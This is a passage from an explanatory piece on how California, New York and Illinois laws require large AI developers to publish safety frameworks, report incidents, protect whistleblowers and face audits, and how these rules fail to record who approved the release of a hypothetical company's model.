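State laws are making some disclosure compulsory for the largest developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York will require both from 1 January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these companies, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

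A report filed within 72 hours will be good evidence of what a company knew by then, but much less reliable on the cause. Anthropic had a week before publishing its July diagnosis and still had to withdraw much of it. California's incident reports need only give the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model, so Larkfield could file a complete report without mentioning its chief executive.

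California's whistleblower rules may prove more useful for telling whether evaluators or decision-makers failed. They forbid retaliation against staff who work on catastrophic risks and report a serious danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. They don't cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR, so they offer little to someone in the position Korbak describes. But large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and share the disclosures, and the company's responses, with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A director who had received a disclosure would find it hard to claim later not to have known about the problem.

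None of these duties requires a company to record who made each release decision, what evidence that person had read and why they went ahead. California comes closest by requiring a developer's framework to describe how the developer reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. That requires Larkfield to publish its procedure, but not to record what happened when it applied the procedure to Heron. An auditor in Illinois could ask for a signed approval if Larkfield's own framework promises one, but will have very little to check if the framework promises only a review by "the appropriate governance function".
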